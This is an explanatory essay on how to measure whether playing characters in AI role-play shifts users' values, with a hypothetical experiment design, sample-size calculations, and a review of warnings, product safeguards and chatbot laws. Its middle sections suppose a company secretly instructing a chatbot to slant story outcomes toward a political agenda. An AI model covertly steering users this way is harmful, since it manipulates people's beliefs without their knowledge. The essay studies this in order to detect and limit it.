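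## How could the effect of a role on a user's values be measured?

A researcher could randomly assign some people to speak for a character they disagree with and others to follow the same story without speaking for him, then compare the two groups' own views over the following weeks. The experiment described here does this with Mara's story. Nobody appears to have run it, and the results in the first table are hypothetical.

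### Who speaks for Oskar

The researcher recruits people who, like Mara, want their country to admit more refugees. Most of them take part in three half-hour sessions over a week. The plot is the same for everyone, including which ships arrive, how many hospital beds the doctor mentions, and how the council votes.

The experiment varies whether Oskar wants to turn the ships away or has no opinion and just runs the harbour, and whether the participant or the AI speaks for him. When the AI speaks for Oskar, the participant plays his clerk, who logs the weather, repairs and arrivals, so that everyone types about the same amount.

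A councillor makes the case against the ships whenever Oskar doesn't, so that groups playing different roles still encounter the same arguments. The researcher saves the speeches of each person who argues as Oskar and reuses them word for word for one person in each of the other groups that get the harbour story. Five people then encounter the same arguments, which only one of them wrote. The plot has to be rigid for the reused speeches to fit, so the story will feel less responsive than a normal chatbot's.

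A fifth group only reads a finished story, and a sixth reads a story about something unrelated.

| What the participant does | Who argues against the ships | Support for turning ships away four weeks later (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks for a hostile Oskar | The participant | 38 |
| Speaks for a neutral Oskar | The AI, as a councillor | 33 |
| Plays the clerk to a hostile Oskar | The AI, as Oskar | 35 |
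| Plays the clerk to a neutral Oskar | The AI, as a councillor | 33 |
| Reads the finished story with a hostile Oskar | Oskar, on the page | 34 |
| Reads an unrelated story | Nobody | 31 |

People who spoke for a hostile Oskar ended 5 points above those who spoke for a neutral one. But a hostile main character may be persuasive whoever speaks for him, and the clerks show by how much, since those who worked for a hostile Oskar ended 2 points above those who worked for a neutral one. The effect of speaking for the view is what remains:

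(38 − 33) − (35 − 33) = 3 points

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, that is 0.15 SD.

The 2-point difference between the two groups of clerks probably reflects identification, because both heard the same arguments and only the speaker differed. The clerks who heard a hostile Oskar ended 1 point above the readers, which is the effect of taking part in the story without arguing. The readers ended 3 points above people who read something unrelated, which is the combined effect of the story's facts, arguments and slant.

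The 3 points for speaking still combine two possible effects, because people who voice Oskar compose arguments and may also come to feel closer to him. Another group could type out speeches that someone else had written, as King and Janis had people read a script aloud in 1956. If copying the speeches changed people's values as much as composing them did, the change would be unlikely to come from looking for reasons.

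Before assigning participants, the researcher should also ask which characters they would like to play. Mara chose Oskar, and playing him may have a different effect on people who would have chosen him than on people who wouldn't.

### What to ask, and when

One question about refugees isn't enough. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked two attitude questions in their first experiment and seven in the next. In the first, the answers barely changed, and they couldn't tell whether the stories had little effect or had changed something they hadn't asked about. In the refugee study, the researcher could ask how many refugees the country should admit, how much it should spend on housing them, and how the participant would vote in a referendum.

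For general values, the researcher could use the three short forms that Rahman and colleagues made from Schwartz's questionnaire, one for each survey. When they first gave all three forms to 100 other people, average scores for the same group of values differed by up to 0.37 points between forms. The shifts they later found after conversations with chatbots were only 0.31 to 0.43 points, so they varied the order of the forms and adjusted for the differences. Anyone measuring Oskar's effect would have to do the same.

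The survey should track scores for security and universalism, along with opinions on related issues such as border spending, policing and foreign aid. It should also include an issue unrelated to the story, such as a tax on sugary drinks. If answers to that question also changed, participants might simply be using the scales differently.

A donation shows whether people will pay to support what they say they believe. The researcher could give everyone a £5 bonus and let them donate any part of it to a refugee charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus, and a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about a non-political topic. The same paper cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so donations and attitude questions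 can't substitute for each other.

The researcher should preregister one of these outcomes as the main test. For Mara, the obvious choice is the attitude to refugee admissions four weeks after her story ends, because she votes around then.

The first survey should take place about two weeks before the story, with the refugee questions mixed with others, so that participants are less likely to remember and repeat their answers. The second should come straight after the last session. It would detect a short-lived shift, like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study that had disappeared by the next task. The third, four weeks later, could also detect a delayed effect like the one Zhu and colleagues may have found among devil's advocates.

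### Getting the participant's own answer

Each session should end with a clear break so that participants don't fill in the questionnaire as Oskar. They close the story, spend two minutes describing their own day, and then read an instruction to answer as themselves.

It may also help to include a separate question for Oskar's opinion in the survey. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, examined "response substitution", in which people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one asked. For example, a diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible. People exaggerated how much their opinion had changed much less when Graham and Coppock let them state that opinion first.

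By analogy, the survey could ask participants how Oskar would answer and then how they would answer themselves. This is untested with role-players, and thinking about Oskar again could influence the second answer. The researcher could ask a random half of participants the Oskar question first. If that half sounded less like Oskar when answering for themselves, some of the others were probably still in character, although the question might also have pushed people away from him. The survey four weeks later needn't mention Oskar, and few people would still be playing him by then.

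Participants should also not learn that the study is about their opinions until it ends. Rahman and colleagues told people the study was about advice-giving and assessing AI models, then revealed its real purpose at the end and let anyone withdraw their data. Researchers could describe a study of Oskar as research on what makes interactive fiction enjoyable, and include real questions about that.

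Participants who know the study's purpose could give the answers they think the researcher wants (a demand effect) or resist the story. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade weakened its influence on all 60 policy issues. At the end, the researcher should ask all participants what they thought the study was about and repeat the analysis without those who guessed correctly.

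### Scoring how the AI steers

A fixed plot stops the AI from deciding whether a town that opens its harbour burns, but the AI still writes the descriptions and most of the other characters' replies. To measure steering, scorers who don't know which group a transcript came from could mark each AI passage that makes admitting the ships look better or worse. A simple score is

(A − F) / (A + F)

where A is the number of passages that count against admitting the ships and F is the number that count in favour. A story with 18 against and 12 in favour scores 6/30, or 0.2. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two sides are balanced.

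The scorers should count characters' reactions and plot events as well as arguments. If the council cheers whenever Oskar speaks, or every passenger who gets ashore turns out to be a thief, the story is pushing Mara toward one side even if it contains no argument for that side.

They should also record how many factual claims a story makes and how many are true. A story with three passages against and two in favour also scores 0.2, but would probably influence Mara less than one with 30. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI writing freely made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while one limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and persuaded people less. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

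An AI model could do most of the scoring, but people would need to check a sample because many of the flags from Moore and colleagues' classifier were wrong.

Steering scores alone can't show that steering changed anyone's mind. A player who writes harsh speeches may draw harsher replies from the AI, so the player's attitude could be causing the score. To test steering properly, the researcher would have to randomise it. For example, disease could break out after a ship docks in a randomly chosen half of the stories, and two of the passengers could turn out to be nurses in the other half.

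### How many people it would take

Going by the tuition-fee essays and the debating tournaments, the effect of speaking for Oskar is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 SD. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at the 5% significance level. For comparing two groups, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give a formula that works out as

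n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2 SD needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so 0.1 SD needs about 1,570.

The effect of speaking for Oskar is harder to estimate because it is a difference between two effects, which involves four group averages and the chance error in each. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, gives the standard error of such a difference as 4/√N, where N is the total number of people in four equal groups and scores are in standard deviations. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. If it is 0.2 SD,

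0.2 = 2.8 × 4/√N

so N is 3,136, or 784 people in each of the four groups.

Even 392 people per group may be too few. Suppose that speaking for a hostile Oskar instead of a neutral one shifts people by 0.2 SD, and that hearing a hostile Oskar instead of a neutral one shifts them by 0.06 SD. Detecting the difference of 0.14 SD would take 1,600 people per group, about four times as many. The methods blog Data Colada reaches the same multiple for an effect that shrinks by 70%, as in this example. A study that is much too small may also exaggerate the effect it finds. In an example from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, statistically significant results from a study with 10% power overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

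Surveying participants before the story as well as after it reduces the number a study needs, because people who start with higher scores tend to finish with higher scores whichever story they get. If the before and after scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about half as many participants (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

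But 0.7 is probably too high. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials. The correlations averaged 0.50 and tended to fall as the time between measurements grew. Opinions on refugees may be more stable than patients' reports of their health, but it is safer to plan for 0.5, which reduces the required sample by only a quarter. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) describes how to correct the sample size partway through if the guess is wrong, without revealing who is in which group.

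The number of participants needed also depends on the analysis. Subtracting each person's first score from their last multiplies that number by 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two scores. This makes no difference when r is 0.5 and requires more people when r is lower. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) also shows that the change in a score is usually negatively correlated with the starting score, so people who start high tend to rise less or fall more. A regression that compares the final scores of people with similar starting scores avoids both problems.

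Finally, some participants won't return for the follow-up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 of 4,055 participants (69%) answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. If 70% return after four weeks, the researcher has to divide the required number by 0.7 to find how many people to recruit.

| What the study should detect | People per group, no first survey | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.5, with 30% dropout |
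|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD between two groups | 392 | 200 | 294 | 420 |
| 0.1 SD between two groups | 1,570 | 800 | 1,180 | 1,680 |
| 0.2 SD between two effects | 784 | 400 | 588 | 840 |

If more people drop out of one group than another, recruiting extra people doesn't fix the resulting bias. Those who hated speaking for Oskar might be the least likely to return, which would make him look more persuasive than he was. The researcher should report the return rate for each group and check how much the result could change under different assumptions about the missing people.

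Some participants will also refuse the role, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If a sixth of the players let Oskar welcome the ships and were unaffected, an average effect of 0.2 SD would shrink to about 0.17. The researcher should still keep these players in the main analysis, as Zhu and colleagues did.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the study finds no statistically significant effect of speaking for Oskar, the role may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect an effect. Psychologists often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and most of these claims rested only on a non-significant result.

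A study can show that an effect is smaller than some limit, though not that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 SD in either direction, and then tests separately for effects of 0.2 or more and of −0.2 or less. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by that standard. Equivalently, the researcher can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

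For example, suppose that speaking for Oskar appears to shift people by 0.03 SD. With a correlation of 0.5 and 588 people per group in the final survey, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.15, so the study can rule out an effect of 0.2. With 50 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.43, so the study can't rule out an effect of 0.2 in either direction.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which two groups of 200 people differ in mood by 0.32 points. The difference is statistically significant, but the data also rule out a difference of half a point, the smallest that the researchers in the example care about. Isager recommends a three-sided test, which checks whether an effect is below, within or above the range that is too small to matter. Sometimes the data can't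 settle which, and the researcher has to report an inconclusive result.

The researcher has to justify the limit and choose it before seeing the data. If opinions form a bell curve centred on the point where people switch from voting yes to voting no, a shift of 0.2 SD moves about 8% of players across that point, and 0.1 SD about 4%. In a close referendum, 4% could matter if many people played such roles. Riesthuis found that psychologists often gave no adequate reason for their limits and sometimes set them after collecting the data.

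Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. According to Lakens, comparing two groups requires 429 people in each with a limit of 0.2 SD, and 1,713 with a limit of 0.1 SD. These figures assume the true effect is zero. Testing the difference between two effects with the 0.2 SD limit doubles the requirement to 858 people per group. With a correlation of 0.5 and 30% dropout, the researcher would need to recruit about 920 people for each of the four playing groups and 460 for each of the two reading groups, or about 4,600 in total.

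That sample is large but feasible, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* involved 6,923 people. At the roughly $12 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid, paying everyone in the proposed study for two hours would cost about $110,000.

### Measuring products people already use

A company that runs a role-play app can randomly vary the app's features, though it can't assign its users to play Oskar for three weeks. For example, it could suggest lines to half the users for their characters while the other half write everything themselves, then survey both groups about their attitudes.

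The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is a good model because people used the chatbots normally. Results from the group that had one openly persuasive conversation also showed that the attitude questions could detect a change. Without that group, insensitive questions might have explained the tiny effect of covert argument.

Such experiments are harder when users choose their own roles. Suppose an app shows Oskar on the home screen to half its users, and one in ten of them plays him. Comparing players with non-players would be misleading, because people who choose to play a stern harbourmaster may already differ from those who don't. Comparing everyone who was shown Oskar with everyone who wasn't avoids this problem, but it dilutes an effect of 0.2 SD among players to 0.02 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes 39,200 survey respondents per group. Character.AI has enough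 users, but a smaller study of people who already play political or wartime stories would be more practical.

Researchers could recruit participants through an opt-in panel. Members would agree to occasional surveys and to randomly assigned changes in their app, and would decide separately whether researchers may analyse their stories. People who volunteer may be more trusting or more interested in research than other users, so the results might not apply to everyone. The surveys should also continue after someone leaves the app. If one version upsets some players and they quit, comparing only the players who stay would mean comparing groups that are no longer random.

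Privacy is a serious problem because people use role-play to explore romance, panic and painful memories. A record linking those stories to someone's political opinions could seriously harm that person if it leaked. The company could score the stories automatically on its own servers and give researchers only the scores, without names. Outside researchers would still need to check the scoring by reading some full transcripts from users who had specifically agreed to this.

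Consent matters even if nobody reads private messages. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-generated comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, but did not tell the forum's users. Its moderators called the experiment unauthorised. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the AI agents' tactics in what it calls a "discontinued field experiment".

Companies already track how long people play, but playing time is a poor measure of influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the AI limited to human speed and message length and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, yet the unrestricted AI moved opinions by 4.2 percentage points more. Someone might also play Oskar for hours because they enjoy seeing him proved wrong.

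Asking users whether a story influenced them is also unreliable. Graham and Coppock describe a poll taken after several women accused Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct when they were minors. In it, 29% of voters said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, if the app asked Mara whether the story had made her more favourable to refugees, she might say yes only because she favours admitting them.

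Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their opinion now, and then what it would have been without the information. Mara would rate refugee admissions and then guess how she would have rated them if she had never played Oskar. In their experiments, this method came much closer to the true effect than asking people directly how they had changed. Their later corrections, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, confirm that asking directly also gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often. But their method still measures what people believe about how they were influenced, and Graham and Coppock found that those beliefs are sometimes wrong.

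## What could limit unwanted influence without ending useful role-play?

The best target for limits is hidden steering by whoever runs the chatbot. Adults can reasonably choose to play roles that might change their own attitudes, and stopping them would also stop debating practice, some kinds of therapy and much fiction. Warning users which way a chatbot is slanted is one of the best-supported remedies, but it leaves most of the persuasive effect intact.

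### Which influence is objectionable?

Suppose a man dislikes how hostile he has become to refugees. He asks a chatbot to let him play a refugee doctor, hoping to see things differently, and he does. His attitude may have changed far more than Mara's will change, but he has little to complain about, because he chose the direction of the change and could have stopped at any time.

A student whose teacher tells her to defend closing the border has less choice. But she and everyone else in the room know which side she has and why. If the teacher assigns sides by lottery, the exercise shouldn't push the class as a whole in either direction, since both sides moved about equally in Schwardmann and colleagues' debates. Giving every student the same side every week would be harder to justify.

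Suppose the company behind Mara's chatbot wants tighter borders and has secretly instructed the chatbot to burn down every town that opens its harbour. This seems wrong even if her opinion moves by only one point, and even if tighter borders are a good idea. She thinks she is finding out what happens to the town, but the company decided that before she started.

People disagree about what makes the company's behaviour worse than the teacher's, and one answer is consent. In its February 2025 guidelines on manipulative AI, the European Commission says that a system using subliminal techniques to help people learn a language isn't manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. Mara agreed to a story, which isn't the same as agreeing to be persuaded.

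Consent to a change in values is harder to give. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people can't fully judge an experience in advance if it will change what they care about. Mara can agree to play Oskar without knowing what it would be like to share his priorities. But people face the same uncertainty when they decide to have a child or move abroad, so it can't be a good reason to forbid the role.

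Another answer is disclosure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. On this view, the open persuasion in Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment was less wrong than the covert persuasion, even though it changed people's attitudes much more. This seems right, although a provider can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about.

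Some people would allow hidden steering towards good ends, such as better health or less prejudice. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and says it falls outside the EU's ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm. That may be the right reading of the law, but users can't tell a company with good aims from one with bad aims if both hide what they are doing. People also disagree about which ends are good, for example on how many refugees a country should admit.

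Vulnerable players also need stronger safeguards than most adults do. A 13-year-old has less settled values than Mara and less practice at noticing when somebody wants something. A person who is losing track of what is fictional can't rely on remembering that the story is made up.

The case for otherwise leaving adult fiction alone is strong. Novelists have long written from the point of view of murderers and bigots, and actors spend months playing them. The experiments so far haven't shown that speaking for a character in AI role-play changes adults' values, so a ban on persuasive villains would make stories worse and take away something people enjoy to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated.

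The main reply is that a novel is the same for every reader, so critics can point out its slant, whereas a chatbot writes a private story for each user and can adapt it to that user's weaknesses. This is a good reason to examine the provider's instructions and look for patterns across many stories, but not to stop Mara from playing Oskar.

### Warnings that name a slant

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Over three rounds of conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold.

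Before the conversation, a random quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it. Everyone else read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Half of them also read about donations and public statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

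Agreement with the misconception, measured from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, 0.93 among those who saw the shorter warning about the opposing party, and 0.86 among those who saw the longer one. The longer warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). Among people who had held a misconception strongly, 34% dropped it completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the longer warning. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than the general notice did.

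People who got the longer warning didn't switch off. They wrote more than the unwarned group and argued back more.

Republicans read that the model leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Everyone talked to the same model, and the warnings made it less persuasive to both parties. A warning can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence whichever way the chatbot really leans, which makes it a crude tool. In this experiment, it mostly kept people from correcting their mistaken beliefs. A similar warning might make Mara doubt the ship's doctor even when his figures were accurate.

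Several differences may explain why these warnings worked when Williams-Ceci and colleagues' more general warnings about slanted writing suggestions did not. People warned that an AI is "biased against your party" know which arguments to distrust and have a motive to distrust them. In a conversation, the AI's claims are also clearly not their own, and they can answer them in the next turn, whereas a writing suggestion continues the writer's own sentence.

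The co-writing experiment may also have been too small to detect a similar benefit. If the suggestions shifted attitudes by about 0.4 SD, a 28% reduction in that shift would be about 0.11 SD. Detecting this in a simple comparison of two groups would require roughly 1,250 people in each, and the whole experiment had 1,097. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the number needed, but probably not by enough.

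DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants spoke as themselves and were free to argue back, but if the chatbot is slanted in Oskar's favour, Mara has to agree with it while she is in character. She would have to argue with it outside the story, and she might not bother. The researchers also measured beliefs only once, straight after a short conversation, so the warning's effect might wear off over three weeks of play.

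### Playing the part of the AI

Another approach is to teach people how chatbots work before they meet a persuasive one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word of a text, then copy example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would score higher for pleasing people. During the tutorial, they also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

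The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to use LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels.

The chatbots were less likely to persuade people who had used LLMimic (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). For example, if they had persuaded 40% of the people who watched the video, this odds ratio would mean they persuaded about 28% of the people who used LLMimic.

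That would be a useful reduction, but the plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect. The payments were also imaginary, and there was no follow-up. Agreeing to a donation and choosing a hotel are decisions, so the result may not carry over to attitudes, let alone values.

LLMimic also made people less likely to give to the charity, so like the political warnings, it may reduce good and bad influence together. The amounts people gave hint at a more selective effect, but few people in each group paid, so the averages are unreliable. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 compared with $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61).

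LLMimic is itself a role-play, but the study doesn't show that a role can change the person who plays it. Its users also learned things that the video didn't cover, including how chatbots persuade. No group simply read the same material, so playing the model may have made no difference. People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose, but those ratings didn't explain the effect.

### Leaving the role

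Mara could also deliberately leave Oskar behind after each session, which drama therapists call de-roling. A patient might take off a costume, say their own name, or imagine the character in an empty chair and talk about him as a separate person. Live role-players often debrief after an intense game. Taking off the hat in the oxytocin experiment had a similar purpose.

Therapists and players mostly use these practices to deal with leftover feelings and to make clear who is speaking. The practices seem sensible for that, but they may do much less about a change of attitude. Taking off a hat can stop Mara from answering as Oskar, but it won't remove an argument that she thought of while playing him and still finds convincing.

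Psychology experiments give another reason for caution. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students invented scores on a judgement task, then told them the scores were invented. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it.

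By analogy, reminding Mara that the siege never happened probably isn't enough. Explaining how Oskar's views might linger could work better, although knowing about the effect doesn't seem to protect debaters.

Discussing the role afterward could even strengthen its influence, since psychotherapists use reflection to help role-play change their patients. If the app asks Mara what Oskar has taught her, she may come up with new reasons to agree with him. It might be safer to ask what she would say to him as herself, and which of the doctor's claims she has checked. This is a guess, which researchers could test by randomly assigning players different questions at the end of each session.

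### Changing the product

The most promising design includes a character who argues well for what the player really thinks. If the doctor makes a good case for the refugees, Mara will probably drift less towards Oskar's view, much as the devil's advocates in Zhu and colleagues' study changed their views less than people whose real opinion the chatbot attacked.

This evidence is indirect because the chatbot in those debates never took the player's assigned side. The design protects bad opinions as well as good ones, and the app would need sensitive information about what Mara thinks.

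Other safeguards have less support:

- **Letting users reject suggestions.** This keeps the AI's words out of the text but not out of the user's head. People who accepted none of the slanted suggestions in the co-writing experiment still moved towards the AI's side. Showing suggestions only on request would reduce exposure, but those experiments didn't test it.
- **Announcing the scenario and any steering.** Disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade makes its arguments less effective, at least in ordinary conversations. Fiction is more awkward, because "every town that opens its harbour will burn" gives away the plot. A notice could say instead that the scenario makes a case against open harbours. This is untested in role-play.
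- **Not writing the user's feelings.** The As-If Machine follows this rule, but whether it reduces influence is untested.
- **Breaks out of character.** A pause could give Mara time to notice that she has been nodding along. The experiments on AI role-play didn't test this either, and users can easily click past a reminder.

The timing of breaks also matters. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study changed their attitudes to satellite security after about six minutes of writing. A break reminder that appears after three hours may help someone who is playing too much, but it comes too late to prevent such a shift.

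A provider can't disclose steering that it hasn't noticed. It could find some of it by scoring the plots of thousands of stories, as a researcher would score Mara's, and checking whether open harbours burn more often than closed ones. Nobody would have to stop playing or see a warning.

### What the law covers

Existing rules on chatbots mostly concern other dangers, as the table shows.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
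|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | In force since February 2025 | Manipulation that causes significant harm |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm, and chatbots that people mistake for humans |
| California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 | The safety of children who use companion chatbots |
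| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force | Sexual and other unsuitable content for children, and support in a crisis |

The EU ban comes closest to Mara's situation. According to the Commission, it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
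3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A small, gradual change in Mara's attitude would almost certainly fall outside the ban, even if the company intended it. Secretly burning every open town might count as a manipulative technique, and voting differently in the referendum is a decision. But the Commission says minor influence isn't enough. The main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a different vote isn't obviously any of these.

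The ban can cover gradual influence, because the Commission counts cumulative and long-lasting effects when it judges how serious a harm is. One of its examples is a companion app that influences users' feelings and opinions and makes them emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover an app that is merely appealing and keeps people engaged.

The ban can also apply when a company doesn't intend the manipulation. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal to cover unintended effects. The Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely serious harm. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the ban requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German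 regulator.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission warns that practices designed to keep children dependent on a service could help shape their values and beliefs. But even for a child, the ban doesn't cover a change of values without significant harm.

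California's SB 243 is more specific. LegiScan's text of the law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a protocol on suicide and self-harm and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law has no rule on persuasion, although a California Assembly analysis had described the bill as a response to the risk of emotional manipulation.

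Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the definition of a companion chatbot probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as mental health. Mara's story could therefore come under the law in a chat app but not in a game.

Adam's Law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets much stricter limits for children. By default, operators will have to limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They will also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in the child, flattering the child excessively, or claiming to be human or to have emotions. The law has no explicit exception for fiction, so it is unclear whether a chatbot playing a ship's captain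 may say that he is frightened.

The law's definition of harm includes severe psychological harm but not a change in attitudes or values, so the law would not stop a teenager from slowly adopting Oskar's opinions. The limits could still reduce the effect by shortening the play. They could also affect Mara, because an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the protections for children to everyone. The operator might then cut off the siege after an hour.

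Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in break reminders for minors. It repeals SB 243's reminders when it takes effect in January 2027, but its own don't become compulsory until July.

### Regulators' pressure and companies' own rules

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services, including Character.AI, and reported that none had meaningful age checks. Australian codes now require such services to provide crisis information and either to prevent sexually explicit content or to check users' ages. A service that breaches a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety was concerned about sexual content, child abuse material and self-harm, rather than changes in users' attitudes.

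In late 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors and offered them guided stories instead. In early 2026, it introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat from its service for under-18s. This is the only measure here that ends one kind of role-play for a whole group. Teenagers write fewer of the character's lines in a guided story, which should reduce self-persuasion, but the app still supplies the plot, the information and any slant.

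AI developers' own rules address manipulation more directly than most of these laws do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbid them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also forbids manipulation, but its honesty rules apply to sincere statements, not to lines written for a character. This exemption is sensible because Oskar has to be able to say false things. But it doesn't settle how to treat a plot that is plainly fiction in every line but in which the harbours always burn.

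These documents also bind only their own companies' models, and a user can't see whether a model is following them. A single player would have trouble spotting a slant, because one story about a burnt town doesn't show a pattern. Finding one would mean comparing many stories, which the law doesn't yet require. The independent audits under Adam's Law begin by 2029 and will check compliance with its rules on children's safety. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.
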